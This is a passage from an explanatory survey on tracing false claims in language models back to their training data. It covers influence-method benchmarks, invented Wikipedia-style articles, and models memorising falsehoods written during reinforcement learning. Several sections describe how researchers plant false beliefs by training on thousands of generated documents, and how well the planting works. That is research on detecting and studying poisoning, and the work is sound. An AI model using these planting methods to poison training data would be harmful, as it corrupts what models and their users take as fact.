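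One of their examples shows that deleting influential documents can be a poor way to correct a model even when some of those documents are harmful, unlike the accurate pages about Elton John. Researchers trying to make a small model less toxic removed the 10% of documents with the highest influence scores for toxicity, and toxicity fell by at most 10%. Removing half the documents cut it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at ordinary language tasks. Common function words and odd tokens in harmless text had received high scores along with toxic passages. When the researchers instead penalised, during pretraining, the small number of tokens most closely tied to toxicity, it fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its earlier level.

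## Planted falsehoods whose source documents are known

Chang and colleagues did not know which passages had taught their model each fact, so they could not check TrackStar's results against the true sources.

To get a false claim with known sources, researchers can invent one, write documents that state it, and train a model on them. If the model repeats the claim when asked about it, it presumably learned it from those documents, so a good tracing method should rank them above all others.

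### Two false beliefs in an Olmo model

A developer with the username siddharthmb trained Ai2's 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model further on about 160 million tokens. According to a copy of the model card (the description released with a model) held by the model-hosting company FriendliAI, 4.9% of the tokens come from planted documents, and the rest is ordinary text from Olmo 3's pretraining mix. There are 8,000 planted documents for each of two false beliefs. One is that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F, and the other is an invented claim about Antarctic geology.

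Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, studied how firmly models hold planted beliefs and published the documents used here. To make the documents, they first described a world in which the false claim is true. A language model then listed types of document that might mention the claim, such as textbooks and news articles, proposed specific documents of each type, wrote them and revised them. In their experiments, Llama 3.3 70B usually came to believe a planted claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. The model trained on the cake documents also used the wrong temperature when they asked it for a baking recipe or the code for a smart oven.

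In the Olmo model, the rate of false answers rose from 5% to 65% for one belief and to 82.5% for the other. All three figures are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests that the developer graded as few as 40 answers per belief. With 40 answers, the 95% intervals would be 50–78% and 68–91%, so chance could explain the gap between the two beliefs but not the rise from 5%.

The developer released the model so that others could test whether tracing methods retrieve the planted documents. The release shows that the planting worked, but the card doesn't include results for any tracing method. The source is a project release, not a peer-reviewed paper.

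The sources of the false answers are also less certain for the cakes than for Antarctica. Olmo 3's pretraining data must contain many recipes that bake bread or pizza at 450°F, and these may have contributed to the wrong answer. If the 5% base rate applies to the cake questions and the model answers 65% of them falsely, about one in thirteen of those false answers might have occurred without any planted documents.

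The mix also contained 1,500 paraphrases of questions from GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, but they did not raise the model's score. This makes them useful for testing tracing methods. If the model solves one of the original questions and a method identifies the paraphrase as the cause, the method has probably found a similar document rather than an influential one.

### Invented functions and sorting rules

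In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (October 2026), Steven Yu and colleagues invented words as well as facts to reduce the risk that the facts had other sources. For their Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT), they added new tokens to the vocabulary of Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, and used them as names of functions and answers. Each fact states that a particular function always returns a particular answer, whatever number the user enters.

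Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the training documents in seven styles, including tutorials, reference pages and test files. Every question has the form "The output of f(67) is", with the new token in place of f. The researchers rejected any document that contained "the output of" or a number from 1 to 100, which they reserved for the questions. A tracing method therefore can't succeed by finding a copy of the question.

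A second task teaches rules for sorting objects into two queues called Cedar and Birch. A rule might send torn suitcases to Cedar and all others to Birch. The questions use new nouns and new combinations of properties, so the model has to apply the rule.

The researchers changed one thing at a time and trained three models for each version. They varied the number of facts and the number of documents that taught each fact, from 1 to 50. In some versions of the function task, they also added one distractor for every real document. A distractor is a single line with the same wording as a question, but about a different function.

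They scored the methods by recall. If 50 documents teach a fact, recall is the share of those 50 that appear in a method's first 50 results.

With 50 facts and no distractors, TRAK's recall on the functions fell from about 0.9 with one document per fact to below 0.1 with 50 documents per fact. Recall for EK-FAC, the method Grosse's team used, fell from 0.70 to 0.45. The other gradient methods never exceeded 0.35. Distractors reduced TRAK's recall to almost zero and lowered EK-FAC's too. No gradient method scored above 0.32 on the sorting rules. The number of facts mattered much less. BM25 did well throughout because the function names and the properties in the rules appear in both the questions and the documents.

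### Evidence in a few tokens

Yu and colleagues then looked at the scores of individual tokens. Gradient methods normally add up or average the influence of every token in a document, but only a few tokens in a tutorial about a function state what it returns.

Averaging only a document's highest token scores can keep random scores from hiding the evidence. In a made-up example, a document has 200 tokens, five of which carry the evidence and score 4 each. The other 195 have random scores that average 0 and typically lie between −1 and 1. The evidence adds 20 to the document's total, while the random scores typically add or subtract about 14. Among 2,500 documents, nearly 200 irrelevant ones would total more than 20 by chance. If a method averages only the ten highest scores in each document, the relevant document scores about 3.2 and an irrelevant one about 2, so the relevant document ranks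 near the top.

The second problem is saturation, which had also troubled TracIn. The researchers replaced the usual loss, −ln p, with the negative log-odds, −ln(p / (1 − p)). The two gradients are

∇(−ln p) = −∇p / p

∇(−ln(p / (1 − p))) = −∇p / (p(1 − p)),

so the first is the second multiplied by 1 − p. The new loss removes this factor. If the model predicts the answer token in a training document at 99%, the factor is 0.01. For an unexpected adjective at 10%, it is 0.9, which makes the adjective count 90 times as much relative to the answer. Repetition probably makes this worse, since a model that has trained on 50 documents about a function predicts its answer more confidently than after one.

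The next table shows the recall of a simple method, the plain product of two gradients, on functions with 50 documents each and distractors.

| Loss | All tokens | Ten highest tokens |
|---|---|---|
| −ln p | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| −ln(p / (1 − p)) | 0.35 | 1.00 |

Together, the two changes raised recall by an average of 35 percentage points for TrackStar and 72 for the plain product across all versions of the tasks, with four other methods in between. In one sorting document, the usual loss gave the highest scores to the names of items, and the document ranked 1,499th of 1,500. With the new loss, words such as "Cedar" scored highest and the document ranked 12th.

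The log-odds result also held up on real facts, in the removal test that Park and colleagues had used. At the largest number of removals, accuracy fell by 8% with standard TRAK and by 40% with the new loss. For EK-FAC, the two changes together increased the fall from 30% to 46%. Keeping only the ten highest tokens changed the fall by at most six points in either direction, so averaging may be a smaller problem outside CATT. Park and colleagues' own version of TRAK had produced a 34% fall, so part of TRAK's apparent gain may come from a weak baseline.

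It is also hard to choose how many tokens to keep. Ten worked very well for functions, while the sorting rules needed more. When the sources are known, a researcher can try several numbers and use the best, but this isn't possible for a real false claim, whose sources are unknown.

### A distractor may be a real influence

The benchmark counts a distractor as a wrong result because it doesn't state the fact. But each distractor ends with the answer token that its paired function returns. If f returns v, its distractor is a line such as "The output of g(42) is v". Training on that line may well make the model more likely to write v after "The output of".

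In that case the distractor is influential but is not a supporting document. TRAK's score would then have fallen to nearly zero partly because CATT counts a correct finding about influence as an error. The same problem arose with the page about Gerlaw City, which TrackStar ranked first for the name of Disneyland.

The benchmark's versions with and without distractors contain the same real documents, so a researcher could check this by comparing the models trained on each. The comparison would measure how strongly each model favours v after the same question, and also after a question about a function that neither model has seen. If the distractors raise the probability of v after both questions, they are part of the cause.

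### Encyclopedia articles about things that don't exist

Text about functions and queues is unlike most of the web. *DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) introduces a test closer to ordinary false claims. Its collection, FakeWiki, has 3,537 invented Wikipedia-style articles about people, places, events and other things that don't exist. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Phi-4 wrote the articles, and another model helped remove titles that seemed to refer to something real.

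Each article has several variants. Some are paraphrases, and others present the same facts in a different setting. Both kinds count as true sources. An anti-document keeps the topic, the names and much of the wording, but leaves out or changes the facts that answer the questions. This similarity to the source makes it a harder test than CATT's distractors.

Li and colleagues trained nine models of about 1 to 8 billion parameters for three passes over the collection, then asked them short questions about the articles. They also reworded the questions in four ways to make their names and phrases less useful for finding the source. A search succeeds if at least one true source is among the first ten results.

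They compared two new methods with eleven ways of searching by text. SteerFuse combines text similarity with a measure of whether a document pushes the model's internal state towards the answer. ScoringModel is a small neural network that learns from examples which documents support which replies. Its training loss for a reply r with true source D⁺ is

−ln [ exp(s(r, D⁺)) / (exp(s(r, D⁺)) + sum of exp(s(r, D)) over the wrong documents D) ],

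where s is the network's score for a reply and a document. If the true source scores 2 and three wrong documents score 0, the loss is 0.34. If one of the three is an anti-document that also scores 2, the loss rises to 0.82. The network therefore has to learn to tell the source from its look-alike.

The table gives the percentage of successful searches, averaged over the nine models.

| Form of the question | Best text search | SteerFuse | ScoringModel |
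|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.7 | 69.2 | 77.2 |
| Many words replaced, with a key to decode them | 39.1 | 30.5 | 44.4 |
| Inside a role-play scenario | 42.9 | 50.1 | 62.5 |
| Surrounded by unrelated text | 36.7 | 47.0 | 59.2 |
| Asked indirectly | 12.0 | 14.5 | 17.7 |
| Average | 37.3 | 42.3 | 52.2 |

ScoringModel beat the best text search in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and question form. The comparison favors text search in one way, because the researchers picked the best of the eleven text-search methods separately for each combination. But none of the eleven is BM25, which beat gradient methods in several earlier tests. The only ones that compare exact wording use MinHash, which quickly estimates how much two whole texts overlap. They almost never succeeded, as expected when comparing a short answer with a full article. BM25 gives heavy weight to rare words, such as invented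 names, so it might have narrowed the gap considerably.

The search may not be the only cause of the low scores for indirect questions. A model that misinterprets an indirect question may make up an answer that has no source article.

Anti-documents can cause the opposite problem. The models were trained on the article variants, apparently including the anti-documents. If an article says a fictional bridge opened in 1902 and its anti-document says 1911, a model might answer 1911. The anti-document would be the likely source of the answer, but the benchmark would count that attribution as wrong. This case matters most for tracing false claims, where a page with the error and a page with the correct fact may differ by only a single date.

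ScoringModel also has to be trained on replies whose sources are known. The researchers used 80% of the articles for training and the rest for testing. The test articles were new to it, but the same language models had written them in the same way, and it may have learned to recognise how these models remove facts from a text. Nobody has a comparable set of replies and sources for errors from ordinary pretraining. Li and colleagues warn that a document's high rank doesn't prove that it caused the reply.

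### From planted documents to scattered errors

The planted text is far more concentrated than most errors on the web. The cake documents make up about 2.4% of the tokens in the Olmo mix. Each update used about 512,000 tokens, so if the documents were evenly mixed, about 25 of them contributed to every update. In the 5.9 trillion tokens of Olmo 3's full pretraining mix, the same 8,000 documents would make up about one token in 1.5 million, and at the same update size, one of them would appear about every 1,400 updates.

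A model can forget what it learned between such rare examples. Ai2 describes an experiment in which Minjoon Seo of KAIST, a South Korean university, and colleagues resumed the pretraining of OLMo from early, middle and late points with invented information mixed in. The model learned particular facts and later forgot them. In the planted tests, the invented text is part of the last data the model trains on, so the model has had little time to forget it when the tracing begins.

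Concentrated training may also leave marks that make tracing easier. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that training on a narrow subject changes a model's internal states so strongly that simple tools can reveal the subject. Mixing in ordinary pretraining text largely removed the effect. The Olmo mix is 95% ordinary text, but the FakeWiki and CATT models were trained only on invented material. ScoringModel can use the internal states of the model it is tracing, so its results may partly depend on such marks.

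Slocum and colleagues also found that false claims were easier to plant when the model already assigned them a higher probability. Changing how credible the people and institutions in the documents appeared made little difference. Models applied a planted belief in new situations better after training on varied documents than on paraphrases of one text, although both worked about equally well for direct questions. On the web, an error often spreads as copies of a single page. A model that has learned such an error may repeat it when asked directly but not use it elsewhere. Experiments that plant beliefs with thousands of different documents would not reveal this.

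The planted tests more closely match what happens when developers update a model with newly collected text. *Layer of Truth* (2025) describes the risk that false statements in such text will pull a model away from facts it learned earlier simply by recurring often enough. The new text is much smaller than the original corpus, so a widely repeated rumour could make up a noticeable share of it.

Sindlinger and colleagues studied the other extreme, scattered real facts, by retraining. Influence methods had to find the sentences behind each lost fact among a sample of five million others. At best, 26% of the top ten results for the Wikipedia model contained both names in the fact, and 35% did for a model trained on other public text. The same methods reached 86% for one grammatical pattern, the use of "there are" with words such as "few". The figures for facts might improve, since the models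 were small and the researchers did not try the log-odds loss, but they are far from the perfect recall in CATT's best case.

Their experiment also produced a kind of error that doesn't come from a planted falsehood. Removing sentences sometimes helped a model answer a question it had previously got wrong. The researchers think that, for example, a model without the sentences about Warsaw was less likely to name it as the capital of another country, so it could correctly answer "Prague" for the Czech Republic. If so, the original wrong answer came from true statements about Poland. A benchmark that plants a false claim and checks whether a method finds the pages stating it can't test whether the method would find those true statements.

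The planted tests also don't show what a method does when a false claim has no source in the training data. Every method returns a ranked list, so some document always comes first, even when none is the source. One way to test this would be to leave a fifth of the FakeWiki articles out of a model's training, ask the model about their subjects, and check whether the top results score lower than they do for articles it trained on. If they don't, a high score is not evidence that the model repeated an error rather than making one up.

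Causes spread across many training examples are hard to remove even when researchers have the exact training data. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee studied habits that OLMo models pick up from example answers in post-training, such as using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue or telling users that their feelings are valid. They used several tracing methods to find the responsible examples, filtered them out and retrained the models, but this had little effect on most of the habits. These are matters of style rather than false claims, but a wrong answer that comes from thousands of weak associations may be just as hard to remove.

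## False facts a model writes during its own training

The planted falsehoods existed as files before training began, but in reinforcement learning a model trains on text it has just written, which developers usually discard after each update. A false claim the model picked up this way may have no source in any published corpus, including post-training data like the data where Ai2 found the wrong cutoff date.

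*LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) tests whether models remember the false statements they write during this stage.

### How a correct answer rewards a false statement

In one illustration, a model correctly answers a question with "Mount Everest". Before answering, it writes that Everest is in Arizona and is 3,000 metres tall, then takes both statements back. The scoring program checks only the final answer, so the whole text earns the reward, including the false statements.

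A rollout is one complete reply, including the reasoning, that a model writes during reinforcement learning. In these experiments, the model wrote eight rollouts for each question. A rollout scored 1 for a correct answer in the required format, 0.2 for the right format alone and 0 otherwise. The training method, GRPO, then compared each rollout with the others for the same question:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the eight) / (standard deviation of the eight rewards).

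The update makes every token in the rollout more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, so the words about Arizona get the same push as the words "Mount Everest".

When all eight rollouts follow the format and k of them are correct, each correct one has an advantage of √((8 − k)/k). That is 0.38 if seven are correct, 1 if four are, and 2.65 if only one is. A false statement in a correct rollout is therefore reinforced most strongly on questions the model rarely answers correctly. Atmakuru and Goyal found that models remembered falsehoods better when they came from harder questions, and suggest this as a possible reason.

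Lucky guesses probably make the problem worse. One of the two question sets was multiple choice with four options, so a model guessing at random would get at least one of eight rollouts right about 90% of the time (1 − 0.75⁸). The update would then reinforce whatever justification the model had made up for that answer.

### Measuring what the model remembers

The researchers trained four Qwen3 models, Olmo 3 7B Think and OLMoE on 3,609 questions from each of two sets, QuALITY and TriviaQA. QuALITY asks about 265 books and articles, which the models read in additional pretraining and then answered questions about from memory. TriviaQA asks about general knowledge. For each question with both right and wrong rollouts, the researchers picked a correct rollout at random, and GPT-4.1-mini looked for a false statement in it by checking the book or article or searching the web. One researcher checked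 200 TriviaQA statements by hand and agreed that 98% were false.

GPT-4.1-mini then turned each falsehood into a multiple-choice question. For the Everest example, the question would be "Where is Mount Everest located?", with Arizona as one of four options. The model "recalls" the falsehood if it picks that option. The memorisation score of a false statement h is

m(h) = (average recall at later checkpoints) − (recall at the last checkpoint before the model wrote h),

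where a checkpoint is a saved copy of the model. Suppose a model writes the Arizona statement between the third and fourth of the eight checkpoints. If it doesn't pick Arizona at the third, and picks it at four of the five later ones, the score is 4/5 − 0 = 0.8. The reported figures are averages over many statements, in percentage points.

The average score was 4.83 points, so the models picked about five more of every hundred false statements after training on them. Recall rose by only 0.17 points for falsehoods from 1,000 questions in each set that the models never trained on. A third group of falsehoods came from rollouts with wrong final answers, which the updates make less likely. The table gives averages over the six models, in percentage points. The last two columns come from a version of the test in which "None of the above" replaced one of the other options.

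| Source of the false statement | Memorisation score, QuALITY | Memorisation score, TriviaQA | Change in choosing "None of the above", QuALITY | Change in choosing "None of the above", TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout with a correct answer | +5.7 | +4.0 | −8.2 | −6.3 |
| Question the model never trained on | +0.5 | −0.1 | +1.1 | −1.2 |
| Rollout with a wrong answer | −0.2 | −2.0 | +10.4 | +5.5 |

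The first and last rows are the best evidence that the reward is the cause. The same models wrote both kinds of falsehood during the same training, but the rate at which they chose "None of the above" moved in opposite directions depending on whether the final answer was correct. For falsehoods from correct rollouts, that rate fell by 7.23 points on average. Atmakuru and Goyal call this a fall in abstention, although choosing that option means rejecting the alternatives, which is not quite the same as admitting ignorance.

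### How large the effect is

Atmakuru and Goyal acknowledge that the multiple-choice test doesn't measure how often a model would state the falsehood in an ordinary reply. They use it only to detect whether training makes recall more likely. They also tracked the probability that the models would write the false statement when asked the original question, which is closer to normal use. That probability rose sharply after the model trained on the statement and stayed higher, while falsehoods from untrained questions showed no comparable rise. Atmakuru and Goyal did not count falsehoods in free answers.

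The models also favoured many of these falsehoods before the update. On QuALITY, they picked the false option about 74% of the time before training and 79% after. On TriviaQA, the rate rose from 40% to 44%. Their initial preference isn't surprising, since the models had made up the false statements themselves and GPT-4.1-mini wrote the other options without seeing the story.

Reinforcement learning also makes a model more confident in what it already tends to say, whether or not it trains on the particular statement. On QuALITY, recall of falsehoods from correct rollouts rose by 11.3 points between the first and last checkpoints, while recall of falsehoods from untrained questions rose by 7.5. On TriviaQA, they rose by 4.4 and 2.1 points. The differences are 3.7 and 2.4 points, so training on a particular falsehood may raise its recall by closer to three points than five.

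In a sample of 200 TriviaQA questions, 39 happened to include the correct fact among the options. On these questions, over one pass through the training data, the models' picks of the correct fact fell from 27 to 15, while picks of their own falsehood rose from 8 to 14. Picks of other wrong options also rose by six, so training on the falsehoods can't be the only reason the models got worse at these questions.

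Further training did not remove the falsehoods. After a second pass through the questions, recall was generally at least as high as it was just after the model first trained on them. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, but this lowered the average QuALITY score by only 0.52 points. PPO, another common training algorithm, produced similar scores.

### Statements the model takes back

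The models remembered falsehoods they had retracted, as in "Everest is in Arizona. No, wait", almost exactly as well as those they did not retract, even though a reader of the whole text would not be misled by the retracted ones. On TriviaQA, the average scores differed by 0.08 points, and the differences were not statistically significant for any model. In a sample, 87% of the retracted statements and 91% of the others were correctly labeled, and errors at that rate would shrink any real difference by only about a fifth.

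The update explains this fairly well. It raises the probability of "Arizona" after "Everest is in", and separately raises the probability of "No, wait" after the false sentence. The model learns to make the mistake and then correct it, but a multiple-choice question leaves no room for the correction. A pretraining document that quotes an error to reject it could have the same effect.

One of the published TriviaQA rollouts contains both kinds of statement. Asked which island separates the two largest waterfalls at Niagara, the model first writes that the largest are the Horseshoe and Bridal Veil Falls, then replaces Bridal Veil with the American Falls. It later writes that people sometimes describe the island as part of the "Niagara National Forests", and never corrects this, although the island is in a state park. The final answer, Goat Island, is right.

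### Why developers train this way

Developers have a good reason to apply this kind of training to factual questions. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) reports that reasoning lets models retrieve facts they practically never produce without it, partly because recalling related facts leads them to the right one. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that reinforcement learning can teach models to get better at recalling facts through reasoning. Atmakuru and Goyal's models also improved after two passes, with accuracy on new questions rising by an average of 8.9 points on QuALITY and 3.2 on TriviaQA.

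*Thinking to Recall* also found that false statements in the reasoning make a correct final answer less likely. Rewarding correct answers should therefore discourage falsehoods that lead the model to a wrong answer. The falsehoods that remain are mostly those that didn't affect the answer, and the reward does nothing to remove them.

It is unclear how much remembering these false facts contributes to the errors of reasoning models in general. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the reasoning models it tested were less factual than the models they were built from, with DeepSeek-R1 as an exception. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (Li and Ng, 2025) offers other explanations, including that rewards based only on the final answer make training erratic. Remembered falsehoods would mostly affect questions close to the training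 questions, so they can't easily explain errors on unrelated topics.

Li and Ng propose rewarding factually correct steps and penalising false ones. This requires a program that can check every step, which takes a lot of computation when the reasoning is long. Atmakuru and Goyal also ask how to treat a falsehood that the model retracts. Penalising it might discourage the model from trying out ideas and rejecting them, which is useful in mathematics.

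### From fabrication to memorised error

The origin of a false claim can change during a single training run. GPT-4.1-mini often flagged statements about events that do not appear in the QuALITY stories. If the rest of the corpus contains neither the event nor anything that corrects it, the statement is a fabrication when the model first writes it. If the rollout then earns a reward, the model trains on the statement. When it later makes the same claim, it is partly repeating an error from its training text, although that text never appeared in a published corpus. The Everest statement would start as a misrecalled fact, since any large corpus contains the mountain's location, and could become a memorised error in the same way.

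A corpus search can't detect the change, because the claim would still look like a fabrication or a misrecalled fact. Repeating the question, which exposed DeepSeek-V3's guesses at Kalai's birthday, could also mislead. A model that had trained on one of its own wrong guesses might give the same date every time, and a researcher would look for a web page with that date and find none. A false claim that the model repeats consistently but that doesn't appear in the corpus is therefore a good candidate for an error memorised during reinforcement learning.

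### The records that tracing would need

The published data for this stage is usually just the questions. Ettinger and colleagues released the roughly 100,000 prompts for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning as Dolci-Think-RL, but prompts don't show what the model wrote in response. To trace a claim, researchers would need every rollout, with its training step and reward. The rewards of the other rollouts for the same question matter too, because they determine whether a rollout became more or less likely.

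Storage is not a serious obstacle. Eight rollouts of 10,000 tokens for each of 100,000 prompts would total 8 billion tokens. At infini-gram's seven bytes per token, a searchable index of them would take 56 gigabytes.

Rollouts show what the model wrote, but researchers need checkpoints from before and after an update to tell whether writing it had any effect. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) lists public checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B Instruct at every 60 steps from 60 to 360. These are probably from its reinforcement learning, because earlier stages would have taken far more steps. With such a checkpoint and the rollouts that followed it, a researcher could repeat an update without the rollout that contains the false claim and see whether the model's recall of the falsehood still rises.

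Saved rollouts can also partly replace missing checkpoints. In *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026) saved every rollout from 1,000 steps of training a small Qwen model. They then trained the original base model to predict the saved rollouts in order, ignoring the rewards. Its scores stayed close to the original run's throughout, with average gaps of 0.2 to 1.1 points on four tests. Repeating the original reinforcement learning updates on the saved text failed, because small differences between the new model and the original grew until the new one collapsed.

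This replay would probably be less accurate for false claims. It trains on rollouts with wrong answers and rollouts with correct answers in the same way, while the original training pushed the model away from the wrong ones, so the rebuilt model might remember falsehoods that the real model had learned to avoid. Sheng and colleagues measured test scores, mainly in mathematics, science and logic puzzles, but not what the models recalled from individual rollouts.

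Without records, outsiders can try to get the training text from the model itself. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, gave OLMo 2 13B only the markers that open a user's turn, and it wrote questions and answers very similar to those in its post-training data. Many differed in small details, such as the numbers in the answer options, so matching by wording missed at least nine out of ten of them. The researchers could recognise these copies only because they had the original data. Without that data, a model that wrote "Everest is in Arizona" might be recalling an old rollout or making a new mistake.
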